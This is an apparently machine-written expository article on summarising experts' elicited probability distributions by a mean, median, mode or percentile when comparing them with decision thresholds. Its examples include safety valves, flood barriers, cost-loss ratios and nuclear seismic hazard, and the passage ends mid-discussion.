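# Reducing an Expert's Probability Distribution to One Number for Threshold Decisions

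## From an expert's judgement to a single number

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people to state, as probabilities, what they believe about something nobody can yet measure, such as how often a new component will fail or in what year a technology will arrive. Their answers give an elicited distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the possible values. Many decisions depend on how that curve compares with a fixed limit, or threshold. To make the comparison, someone usually replaces the curve with one number, such as its mean or median.

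Whether a quantity passes a threshold can depend on whether the experts' distribution is summarised by its median or its mean. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), works through a case in which five experts agree that an unknown quantity is equally likely to lie above or below 0.15. They give it a one in four chance of lying below 0.10 and a one in four chance of lying above 0.25. Software fits a smooth curve to these answers, and the mean of the curve is 0.18. The guide doesn't name the quantity, so suppose it is the share of a batch of safety valves that would jam in an emergency, and that a rule forbids installing any batch whose share exceeds 0.17. The batch passes if the rule is applied to the median of 0.15 but fails if it is applied to the mean of 0.18, even though both numbers come from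 the same experts' judgement.

### What analysts ask for

Analysts could ask experts for a mean, but people estimate means poorly when the possible values stretch much further in one direction than the other. Dstl's guide cites a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller, who showed people lopsided samples of numbers. The participants judged the median and the most common value reasonably well, but their estimates of the mean were too close to the median. Unlike experts in an elicitation, they could see the data. The guide assumes that experts have the same difficulty, which seems right because estimating a mean involves weighing every possible value by its probability, including remote ones, whereas estimating a median only involves finding the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below.

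The usual questions therefore concern percentiles, the values below which a stated share of the probability lies. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) sets out the order of questions in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used protocol:

1. The expert writes down a plausible range, outside which the true value would greatly surprise her.
2. She names her median.
3. She splits each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the 25th and 75th percentiles, or quartiles.

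Asking the expert for a range first is meant to counter overconfidence. It also gives her two starting points, one low and one high, whose effects on her median should roughly cancel.

Other protocols use values further from the centre. In the Classical Model, another standard method, experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, as TU Delft's *2.5.1 How to construct experts’ distributions* explains. There is evidence that people judge such extreme values poorly. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports studies in which ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it perhaps as little as 65% of the time. In a small experiment it also describes, some participants first gave a taxi journey time to Heathrow that they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, so people seem to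 interpret both phrases as "very likely". However, *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) reports that experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge than extreme ones, and its own example uses the 5th and 95th. Experiments have not settled which percentiles work better, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical support for almost any choice of method.

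Many organisations skip all this and ask for a best guess with a range. It is then unclear which point of the expert's distribution the best guess represents. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, point out that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers. In a laboratory experiment, Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, showed participants a distribution and asked for their best guess of the next draw. Most answers fell close to the mean, the median or the mode (the single most likely value), and a majority of those matched the mode. Only 5% of the forecasts were based on a percentile. It is therefore safest to interpret a best guess as a mode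 unless the question specified something else.

Dstl's guidance is careful, but to avoid confusing the expert, it tells facilitators to ask for the "most likely" value, which is the mode, and record the reply as the median. This does no harm when the distribution is symmetric. When it is lopsided, the recorded median is too close to the peak. The expert later checks whether she finds all four intervals equally likely, which gives her a chance to notice the error.

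### From three answers to a curve

Three percentiles fix only three points on the curve, so the analyst has to supply the rest. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), the standard method is to pick a family of curves and choose the member that minimises the squared differences between the expert's stated probabilities and those the curve implies.

In the valve example, the experts put 25% of the probability below 0.10, 50% below 0.15 and 75% below 0.25. The best-fitting curve was a gamma curve, which starts at zero, rises to a peak and trails off to the right. A gamma curve with the reported mean of 0.18 and standard deviation of 0.12 puts about 28%, 48% and 77% of the probability below those values. The experts can look at the result and ask for changes.

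The analyst also influences which distribution families are candidates. In SHELF's software, an analyst who enters no limits gets only the normal and the similar but heavier-tailed Student-t. Entering a lower limit adds the lognormal, log Student-t and gamma, and entering an upper limit as well adds the beta. A poor choice of family can misstate what people said. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that asked AI researchers and the public for forecasts by year, replaced its planned gamma curves with more flexible families because the gamma curves failed to capture the answers.

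### Mean, median, mode and percentile

The fitted valve curve is skewed: its right tail is much longer than its left. On such a curve the common summaries separate.

| Summary | Definition | Value on the valve curve | Against a limit of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely value | 0.10 | Below |
| Median | The value with a 50% chance of being exceeded | 0.15 | Below |
| Mean | The probability-weighted average of all possible values | 0.18 | Above |
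| 75th percentile | The value with 75% of the probability below it | 0.24 | Above |
| 95th percentile | The value with 95% of the probability below it | 0.41 | Above |

The mean exceeds the median because it depends on how large the high values are, while the median depends only on how probable they are. If the experts decided that the worst 5% of cases were twice as bad as they had thought, the mean would rise and the median would not change. The curve also gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the true value lies above the limit, which is about 44% here.

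### Computing a mean from three percentiles

An analyst who wants only the mean can skip the curve and take a weighted average of three percentiles. The best-known formula comes from Pearson and Tukey, who gave the median a weight of 0.63 and the 5th and 95th percentiles 0.185 each. On the valve curve those percentiles are 0.037, 0.154 and 0.411, so

mean ≈ 0.185 × 0.037 + 0.63 × 0.154 + 0.185 × 0.411 = 0.18,

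which agrees with the fitted curve. A rival formula, which Roy Swanson proposed in an internal Exxon memo in 1972, puts weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also gives 0.18.

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, tested such formulas on 78 beta distributions whose true means they knew. The Pearson–Tukey weights missed the mean by 0.02% on average and Swanson's by 0.05%. Formulas that use the mode and two extremes did far worse. The original formula from PERT, a project-planning technique, adds the minimum, four times the mode and the maximum, then divides by six; its average error was 42%. Fitting a triangle to the same three values gave an average error of 96%. In the valve case, with a mode of 0.10 and the range of 0 to 0.5 that the experts accepted, PERT gives a mean of 0.15, which is below the limit,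 and the triangle gives 0.20, which is above it.

The better formulas become less accurate as the skew grows. On lognormal curves, which have a long right tail and no upper bound, Keefer and Bodily found that the Pearson–Tukey mean was 1.5% too low when the true mean was about 1.6 times the median, and 8% too low when it was about three times the median. Swanson's weights gave means that were 5% and 19% too low in the same two cases. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, covered a much wider set of shapes. They found that the Pearson–Tukey weights were generally the best of the simple formulas, but all four formulas they compared tended to underestimate the mean when a tail had no bound.

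These tests assume that the expert states her percentiles with perfect accuracy, but people judge extreme percentiles poorly. On a skewed curve, the upper percentile contributes a large part of the result. In the valve calculation, the 95th percentile alone supplies over two-fifths of the mean. If the experts had put it at 0.30 instead of 0.41, an easy mistake to make, the mean would have been 0.16 and the batch would have passed. Keefer and Bodily themselves warn against relying on a general three-point shortcut when a decision switches at a critical level. In such cases they advise asking for enough points to draw the curve properly, especially around that level.

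### The same percentiles with different means

Asking for quartiles avoids the hard questions about extremes, but it does not determine the mean. Quartiles divide the distribution into four equally probable parts, so the mean is the average of the four parts' averages. The experts' original answers were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. If the probability is spread evenly within each part and the top quarter runs from 0.25 to 0.5, the four averages are 0.05, 0.125, 0.20 and 0.375, and the mean is 0.19. If the top quarter runs up to 1 instead, its average rises to 0.625 and the mean to 0.25, even though the three quartiles are the same.

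When a quantity has no upper limit, curves that fit the same judgements can have means that differ without limit. If an expert's quartiles for the damage from an accident are $0.9 million, $1.5 million and $2.5 million, a lognormal curve passes through all three and has a mean of about $2 million. A log Student-t curve can pass through the same points, but its tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. SHELF's fitting function, *fitdist*, has a setting to exclude that family when it picks the best curve. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows a similar problem with symmetric curves: a normal, a Student-t and a Cauchy all pass exactly through one expert's quartiles, and the Cauchy has no mean. The paper discusses asking the expert for more information about the tail, such as her 90th percentile. Otherwise the analyst has to supply the tail, since,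 as *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes, extending a curve beyond the stated percentiles requires assumptions that those percentiles do not contain. A median that the expert gave directly does not depend on those assumptions.

### Thresholds on quantities, dates and probabilities

The valve rule sets a threshold on a quantity, as do limits on radiation dose, financial damage or cost. High values of these quantities are bad, and their distributions usually have a long right tail, so the mean is typically a more cautious summary than the median.

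When the threshold is a date, the question is whether something will happen before or after it. If the event is a danger that people must prepare for, early dates are the bad ones, and the same right-hand skew now has the opposite effect, because the mean year is later than the median year and so looks more reassuring. An expert may also give some probability to "never". The mean year then does not exist, but the median still does as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability. Very late answers cause similar trouble, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* excluded any forecast of the year 9999 or later before fitting its curves.

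A threshold can also apply to a probability, as when a regulator requires the annual chance of an accident to stay below 1 in 10,000. The expert is then uncertain about a probability, which Kantor (2019) calls "uncertainty about uncertainty". *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer et al.) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a new security system will fail. The company cannot wait for data, because it would get them only once an attack had happened, so the decision rests mainly on the experts' distribution for the chance of failure. In the accident case, an expert might be 90% sure that the annual chance is 1 in 100,000 but see a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Her median, 1 in 100,000, is a tenth of the regulator's limit, but her mean, about 1 in 9,200, exceeds it. The mean is also the probability she should give if asked how likely an accident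 is next year.

### Why organisations want one number

Laws and standards state limits as single numbers, so someone must choose which feature of an expert's probability distribution to compare with the limit. A rule written in terms of exceedance probability still requires this choice. Allowing at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.17 is the same as requiring the 95th percentile to be at most 0.17.

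A single number is also easy to audit. An inspector with no statistical training can check that 0.15 is less than 0.17, apply the same test to the next batch, and defend the result in a dispute. A single number also fits into a briefing or a spreadsheet cell, and it is often the only input the next model in a chain of calculations can take.

A customer who receives only an expert's median cannot distinguish between very different judgements. Dstl describes two experts who both give a median of 0.50, but one has quartiles of 0.45 and 0.60, while the other is much less certain, with quartiles of 0.30 and 0.75. Asking forecasters to reduce their own distributions to one number can also introduce bias. Engelberg and colleagues compared 3,173 point predictions of American growth and inflation with the probabilities that the same forecasters gave. Most predictions were consistent with the forecaster's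 own mean, median or mode. The rest tended to be more favourable than the forecaster's own probabilities implied, with higher growth and lower inflation. Engelberg and colleagues concluded that surveys should ask for the distribution and compute any summary from it.

Someone still has to choose which summary to use, though the choice sometimes doesn't matter. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2023) observe in *Rationality of Central Tendency Forecasts* that when the mean, median and mode coincide, it makes no difference which of them a forecaster reported.

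## When the choice of summary changes a yes-or-no decision

The mean, median and mode of an elicited distribution rarely coincide exactly, but the choice between two of them changes a yes-or-no decision only when the threshold lies between them. The valve limit of 0.17 lay between the median of 0.15 and the mean of 0.18, so the batch passed on the median and failed on the mean. It would have failed on both with a limit of 0.12 and passed on both with a limit of 0.25.

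When the threshold falls between the candidate summaries, the choice of summary depends on the drawbacks of acting and what acting would prevent, as well as on the distribution.

### How wide the gap can be

The mean and the median never differ by more than one standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution. Hotelling and Solomons published this bound in 1932, and a proof takes one line. Write μ for the mean, m for the median, s for the standard deviation and E for a probability-weighted average. Then

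|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ s.

The first inequality holds because positive and negative deviations can cancel when averaged, but their absolute values can't. The second holds because the median is the point with the smallest average distance to the possible values. The third holds because the standard deviation squares the deviations before averaging them, which gives large ones extra weight.

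The valve curve has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so its median must lie between 0.06 and 0.30. For any limit outside that range, the mean and median give the same answer, so an analyst doesn't need to work out the median. *A sharper bound of the Hotelling-Solomons inequality* (Maruyama, 2023) gives a tighter bound on the gap between the mean and median for a finite list of numbers, such as the estimates of a small panel. The bound depends on how many numbers there are; with five, the gap is at most about 0.82 standard deviations.

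For a curve with a single peak, the limit on the gap between the mean and median tightens to about 0.77 standard deviations. The mode can be up to √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations from the mean. This follows from a 1951 result by Johnson and Rogers, which *On Lower bounds for variance and moments of unimodal distributions* (2013) proves by elementary means. None of these bounds helps when the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

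### The gap on a lognormal curve

A quantity is lognormal when its natural logarithm follows a normal curve. The shape suits quantities that an expert knows only to within some factor, such as "between a fifth of my estimate and five times it". Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, and so do the distances between its summaries:

- mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)
- mode ÷ median = exp(−σ²)
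- probability below the mean = Φ(σ/2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The third formula follows from the first because, on the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2, or σ/2 standard deviations, above the median.

| σ | 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Mode ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 60th |
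| 1 | 5.2 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 69th |
| 1.5 | 11.8 | 3.08 | 0.11 | 77th |
| 2 | 26.8 | 7.39 | 0.02 | 84th |

If an expert's 95th percentile is about twice her median, the mean is only 13% above the median, so few thresholds will fall between them. If her 95th percentile is 27 times her median, the mean is more than seven times the median and about 400 times the mode.

Suppose a town has a river wall 1.2 metres high and must decide whether to put up temporary barriers before the spring flood. Hydrologists describe the peak water level above the bank with a lognormal curve whose median is 1 metre and whose σ is 1. The mode, or most likely level, is 0.37 metres, and the mean is 1.65 metres. Because the wall's height is between the median and the mean, the town puts up the barriers if it plans for the mean, but not if it plans for the median or the mode. The chance that the water tops the wall is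 about 43%.

### The expected-payoff rule

Comparing a summary with a threshold is a shortcut for comparing two actions. Let the payoff difference D(x) be how much better off the town is for having acted if the true water level is x. D is negative at low levels, because the town has paid for barriers it did not need, and positive at high levels. It crosses zero at the threshold t, so a town that knew x in advance would act whenever x was above t.

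The town has only a distribution. Its expected payoff from acting, minus its expected payoff from not acting, is the average of D over that distribution. It should therefore

act if E[D(X)] > 0.

This assumes that the town wants the highest expected payoff, measured in units that already reflect how much it minds a large loss, and that it must choose now. If it could wait, waiting would be a third option. Under these assumptions, a summary can safely replace the distribution if comparing the summary with t always gives the same answer as the sign of E[D(X)]. Whether it does depends on the shape of D.

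### When the payoff difference is a straight line

Suppose that each extra unit of X makes acting better by the same amount k, so that D(x) = k(x − t). Then

E[D(X)] = k(E[X] − t),

which is positive exactly when the mean exceeds t. The result holds for every distribution that has a mean, however skewed, and no other feature of the distribution matters.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an investor, Eve, who can pay a fixed price for a share of a start-up's uncertain future profits. Without taxes, her gain or loss is the return minus the price, so she should invest if her mean forecast of the return exceeds the price. If the return in millions of dollars follows the same lognormal curve as the flood, she should pay up to $1.65 million, even though she will probably get back less than that.

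Taxes can bend the payoff line at the threshold. Ehm and colleagues consider a tax of one half on profits with no deduction for losses, so Eve keeps 50 cents of each dollar she gains but bears the whole of each dollar she loses. The summary that matches this payoff is an expectile, a relative of the mean that weights deviations above and below it differently. The mean is the special case in which the weights are equal. Under this tax, Eve should invest only if half her expected gain above the price exceeds her expected shortfall below it. On the lognormal curve, that lowers the most she should pay from $1.65 million to about $1.26 million.

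### When the payoff difference is a step

Many protective decisions have a different structure: the harm either happens or it doesn't. If the water tops the wall, the town floods and suffers a loss L; if the water stays below it, the town suffers nothing. Barriers cost C and prevent the whole loss. The payoff difference is then −C when X is at or below t and L − C when X is above it, which gives

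E[D(X)] = L × P(X > t) − C.

The town should act if P(X > t) exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. How far the water rises above the wall makes no difference.

Meteorologists have long used this rule to judge how useful a forecast is. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) and reports results for a range of cost-loss ratios, because different users of the same forecast face different costs. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to AI forecasts of extreme rain over the next six hours. The model produces many simulated outcomes, and the share that reach a given rain rate serves as the exceedance probability. The score at each cost-loss ratio measures how much expense the forecast saves users, on a scale where the best policy based only on long-run frequencies scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

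The same rule can be stated in percentiles. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, show that acting when the exceedance probability reaches C/L is equivalent to acting when the (1 − C/L) percentile reaches t. For example, if protection costs a tenth of the loss, a 10% chance of exceeding t justifies it, and the chance is at least 10% exactly when the 90th percentile is at or above t. Ehm and colleagues reach the same result through a bet. Someone who can stake $10 to collect $100 if X exceeds t should accept if her 90th percentile for X is above t.

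For the town, the percentile that matters moves with the price of the barriers:

| Cost-loss ratio | Percentile to compare with 1.2 m | Its value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90th | 3.60 m | Put up barriers |
| 0.3 | 70th | 1.69 m | Put up barriers |
| 0.5 | 50th | 1.00 m | Do nothing |
| 0.9 | 10th | 0.28 m | Do nothing |

Suppose a flood would cost $100,000, and the expected loss without barriers is about $43,000. Barriers are clearly worth buying at $10,000 but not at $50,000. A town that looked only at the median would decide wrongly at $10,000 and correctly at $50,000, while a town that looked only at the mean would do the reverse. The median is reliably correct only when C/L is one half, because at any other ratio some distributions put the median on the wrong side of the threshold.

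The mean does not correspond to a fixed cost-loss ratio. On this curve it is the 69th percentile, so comparing it with the wall is equivalent to using a ratio of 0.31. If σ were 2, the mean would be the 84th percentile and the implied ratio would be 0.16. An organisation that always compares the mean with its limit therefore acts on smaller chances of harm when the lognormal is more skewed, although nobody there may have chosen that policy.

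A decision can also be wrong when the summaries agree. If the wall were 2 metres high, the mode, median and mean would all be below that height, but the chance of a flood would still be 24%, which is more than enough to justify barriers that cost a tenth of the loss.

#### Partial protection and variable amounts

Barriers may prevent only part of the loss. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers this case, where M is the total cost if someone acts and the event still happens, including the price of the action. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/(L + C − M). If $10,000 barriers prevent only half of a $100,000 loss, M is $60,000 and the required probability rises from 10% to 20%, so the town should use the 80th percentile instead of the 90th. When the barriers work perfectly, M equals C and the formula reduces to C/L.

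The percentile rule can also be used to decide how much protection to buy. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues treat this choice as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each additional unit. Suppose each metre of barrier costs C and each metre of water above the barrier costs L. The town should keep adding height as long as the chance that water will reach the added height exceeds C/L. If C/L is 0.1, it should stop at the 90th percentile, 3.6 metres.

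#### When experts are overconfident

These comparisons are right only if events happen as often as the experts state. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that otherwise the user has to adjust the cut-off. Suppose that past floods exceeded the hydrologists' 90th percentile one time in four instead of one in ten. When the stated 90th percentile equals the height of the wall, the real chance of a flood is then about 25%. A town with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should start acting while the stated 90th percentile is still below the height of the wall.

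This is a serious problem for elicited distributions because, when protection against a large loss is cheap, the decision depends on the high percentiles, which experts judge poorly.

### When the threshold is a deadline

Suppose a forest owner will harvest in five years, at time T, and can treat the trees against a beetle that has not yet reached the region. Treatment costs C now. If the beetle arrives before T and the trees are untreated, she loses L. She should treat them if the chance of arrival before T exceeds C/L, which is true when the C/L percentile of the arrival date is earlier than T.

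Suppose the time until arrival is lognormal with a median of 10 years and a σ of 1. The beetle then has a 24% chance of arriving within five years. If treatment costs a tenth of the loss, the matching summary is the 10th percentile, 2.8 years, so the owner should treat. If it costs half, the matching summary is the median, so she should not. The mean, 16.5 years, would lead her to leave the trees untreated in both cases, and the mode, 3.7 years, would lead her to treat them in both. The mode gives the right answer in the first case only because it happens to fall within the five years before harvest, and it would give the same answer whatever the treatment cost.

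Early percentiles also change little when an expert thinks the event may never happen. If the owner gives a 40% chance to "never" and spreads the remaining 60% over the same curve, the median rises from 10 years to about 26. The 10th percentile rises only from 2.8 to 3.8 years, and cheap treatment is still worthwhile.

### When the payoff difference is curved

Losses often grow faster than the quantity that causes them, or level off once there is little left to lose. Neither pattern gives a straight line or a step, and then no standard summary is safe. Jensen's inequality at least gives the direction in which the mean errs. It states that for a curve that bends upwards,

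E[D(X)] ≥ D(E[X]),

and that the inequality reverses for a curve that bends downwards.

When D bends upward, a mean above the threshold is sufficient reason to act, because D is positive at the mean and the average of D is at least as large. A mean below the threshold doesn't settle the decision, so relying on the mean can lead to too little protection but not too much. Suppose the benefit of the barriers grows with the square of the water level, so that D(x) = x² − t², and the threshold t is 2 metres. The mean level is only 1.65 metres, but the average of X² on the lognormal curve is 7.39, well above t² = 4, so the town should act. The number to compare with the threshold is the square root of 7.39, or 2.72 metres.

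A downward bend has the opposite effect, so using the mean can lead only to too much protection. If each doubling of the water level adds the same amount to the benefit, D(x) = ln(x/t). The decision then depends on the average of ln X, which for a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median. With the threshold back at 1.2 metres, the mean is above it, but E[D(X)] is −0.18, so the town should do nothing.

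Some payoffs are convex in one range and concave in another. For example, damage may rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off once an insurer covers further losses. Jensen's inequality then doesn't determine whether using the mean overstates or understates the expected payoff, and the median can err in either direction even when a payoff is only convex or only concave. The analyst therefore has to average D over the full distribution.

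### When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability

When an expert gives a distribution for the probability of an accident, p, a single decision about whether to protect against it depends only on the mean of p. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L, protecting changes the expected payoff by pL − C, which is linear in p.

In the earlier accident example, the annual chance was either 1 in 100,000 (90% likely) or 1 in 1,000 (10% likely), with a mean of 0.000109. If an accident would cost $20 billion and a year's protection costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $2.18 million, so protection is worth buying. Using the median of 1 in 100,000 instead would put the expected loss at $200,000 and lead to the wrong choice.

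*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that quantifying uncertainty about probabilities, which official guidance urges analysts to do, often has no value for the decision, and is not worth doing when final actions must rest on the information available now. That is right if the analyst already has the mean. But if the expert has supplied only a best guess, the analyst needs the rest of the distribution to calculate the mean. In the accident example, the unlikely scenario contributes over nine-tenths of the mean.

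A cut-off applied to a probability also implies a cost-loss ratio. In *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to past parole decisions in New York and used it to produce a distribution for the probability of each outcome. Analysts commonly assign a "yes" if the mean of such a distribution is above 0.5. The paper shows three people who would get the same label under this rule but different labels if the analyst used the median or the mode. For a single decision, the mean is the right choice if wrongly choosing "yes" is as bad as wrongly choosing "no", as a cut-off of 0.5 assumes. Falconer and colleagues instead wanted to check whether the model reproduced the experts' uncertainty, so the spread matters too, and they recommend also checking whether 0.5 falls inside the distribution's credible interval.

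The mean of p is no longer enough in three situations.

**Repeated exposure.** Suppose the same unknown annual chance, p, applies for 1,000 reactor-years. The expected number of accidents is 0.109 however the expert's uncertainty is spread, so the mean is still sufficient if losses add up. But the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which rises less steeply as p increases. The mean therefore overstates this chance, giving 10% when averaging over the expert's two scenarios gives 7%. It understates the chance of two or more accidents, giving about 0.5% when the two scenarios give 2.6%. Repeat accidents are more likely than the mean implies because, if the high rate is the true one, it applies in every year. An organisation that a second accident would destroy should not plan with the mean alone.

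**Learning before the final choice.** *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) gives an example from intensive care, where a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for suspected pneumonia. Without further tests, she treats if the probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.2. If a test is available, she withholds treatment below 0.12, treats at once above 0.64 and orders the test in between. A patient with a probability of 0.134 would therefore go untreated if no test were available, but would be tested if one were. The spread of the expert's distribution also matters when the decision-maker can learn more about p, because too narrow a distribution often makes further evidence look less valuable than it is (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*).

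**A rule that requires a stated confidence.** A regulator may ask for 95% confidence that p, the annual chance of an accident, is below 1 in 10,000. The 95th percentile of the expert's distribution for p must then be below that limit. If her bad scenario were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, her mean would be about 1 in 17,000, which is within the limit. But the plant would fail the test, because she would still see a 10% chance that p exceeds the limit and the rule allows at most 5%.

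### What a wrong summary costs

Two summaries can lead to opposite decisions even when the choice matters little. If the town's barriers cost $42,000, the mean and the median still disagree about whether to install them, but the choices are nearly equally good because the expected loss without barriers is $43,000.

In his 1982 doctoral thesis, Max Henrion proposed a measure of the expected loss from ignoring uncertainty, called the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU). It is the expected payoff of the best decision based on the whole distribution, minus the expected payoff of the decision someone would make by treating a single number as certain. Both expected payoffs are calculated using the whole distribution. Henrion uses the mean as the single number, but the same calculation works for any summary. *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (2012), by Henrion and Granger Morgan,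 takes up the same theme.

A common illustration is a traveller who expects to need 100 minutes to get from home to the gate and would lose about 400 minutes by missing the flight. If she ignores the uncertainty, she leaves exactly 100 minutes before departure and misses the flight about half the time. The time she allows for the journey plus the expected delay from missed flights comes to 314 minutes. If she accounts for the uncertainty, she leaves 140 minutes before departure, and this total falls to 151 minutes. The difference of 163 minutes is the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU).

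For a yes-or-no decision, the EVIU of a summary is zero if the summary leads to the right choice, and otherwise it equals the size of E[D(X)]. With barriers at $10,000, a town that relies on the median loses about $33,000 on average, while one that relies on the mean loses nothing. With barriers at $50,000, relying on the mean loses about $7,000 on average and relying on the median loses nothing. If the payoff difference is linear, the EVIU of the mean is always zero. An analyst can use the EVIU to decide whether the choice of summary is worth debating.

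### What a point forecast means

Often an expert supplies only a single number, not the full distribution, and the user has to know which summary it is. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that such a forecast is meaningful only if the person requesting it names the summary, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, or states in advance the scoring rule that sets the penalty for errors.

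The scoring rule determines which number an expert should report. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting her mean if the penalty is the squared error, or her median if it is the absolute error. Gneiting calls a scoring rule consistent for a summary when reporting that summary always minimises the expected penalty.

He illustrates the problem with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. On squared error the statistician does best, with an average of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error the pessimist does slightly better than she does, with 0.96 against 0.97. On relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, the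 optimist does best. The statistician knew the process but reported the wrong summary for two of the three tests. If she had known that absolute error would be used, she could have reported the median, which was less than half the mean, and scored 0.86.

The later paper *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) develops a wider family of summaries, with percentiles and expectiles as its extreme cases, and also requires the scoring rule to fit the summary requested. Some summaries have no consistent scoring rule. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a measure popular in finance that averages the outcomes beyond a chosen percentile.

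For percentiles, the scoring rule can match the decision. A simple rule for the 90th percentile penalizes each unit of underestimation nine times as heavily as each unit of overestimation. Similarly, for a town buying flood protection by the metre with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, a missing metre costs nine times as much as a surplus one. More generally, Ehm and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that is consistent for a percentile, apart from some technical exceptions, is a weighted mixture of yes-or-no bets at different thresholds. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each threshold counts, and a forecaster who ranks first under one rule may not rank first under another.

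Scores for the quality of probability judgements have a similar weakness. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices judged whether blood cells were cancerous. It notes that two sets of judgements can have the same resolution, a standard score for telling cases apart, yet support opposite decisions at different thresholds. It therefore compares whole distributions of judgements.

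A request for a "best guess" fails Gneiting's test because it specifies neither a summary nor a penalty. The most common reply in Kröger and Pierrot's experiment was the mode, which is the best report under a rule that rewards a forecast for landing very close to the truth and treats all other errors as equally bad. A town with a flood wall faces a very different penalty, because it can flood if the forecast is a metre too low, whereas a forecast a metre too high only means putting up some unnecessary barriers.

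## Earthquake hazard at nuclear plants: the mean or the median

Nuclear regulators tell seismologists which summary to use, but they don't all choose the same one. The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how strong an earthquake it must withstand. They get this from a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than any given level. Belgium, Switzerland and Britain take the design value from the mean of the experts' distribution, while Finland takes it from the median. Seismologists have argued over the choice for decades.

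### From experts' weights to a design value

The main result of such a study is a hazard curve. For each strength of shaking, it gives the annual frequency of exceedance, which is the average number of times a year that shaking will exceed that strength. A common measure of strength is peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ means about once in 100,000 years.

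No earthquake record is long enough to measure frequencies that low, so the curve depends on expert judgement. Experts decide where earthquake zones begin and end, how large an earthquake each zone can produce, how common large earthquakes are compared with small ones, and which equation best predicts the shaking at a given distance. Analysts arrange the answers in a logic tree, where each question is a fork and each possible answer is a branch weighted by how much the experts trust it.

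*Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire) gives a small example for the zone around Charleston, South Carolina. The tree has four possible shapes for the zone, five maximum magnitudes, two lengths for the geological record and five rates of activity, which makes 200 paths, each with its own hazard curve. Even the most heavily weighted path has less than 7% of the total weight (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4). Trees for a whole site are larger. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) analyses three Finnish sites with between 2,295 and 6,885 paths each.

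At each level of shaking, the analyst now has a long list of weighted frequencies, which together form an elicited distribution. Averaging them at each level gives the mean curve, and taking the middle value gives the median curve. The regulator sets a target frequency, and engineers read the matching level of shaking off the chosen curve and use it as the design value.

Suppose the experts consider only three models. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with frequencies in units of 10⁻⁵ a year.

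| Curve | Weight | Exceeds 0.05 g | Exceeds 0.10 g | Exceeds 0.20 g | Design value at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.063 g |
| Model B | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.089 g |
| Model C | 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.200 g |
| Median | | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.089 g |
| Mean | | 5.28 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.115 g |

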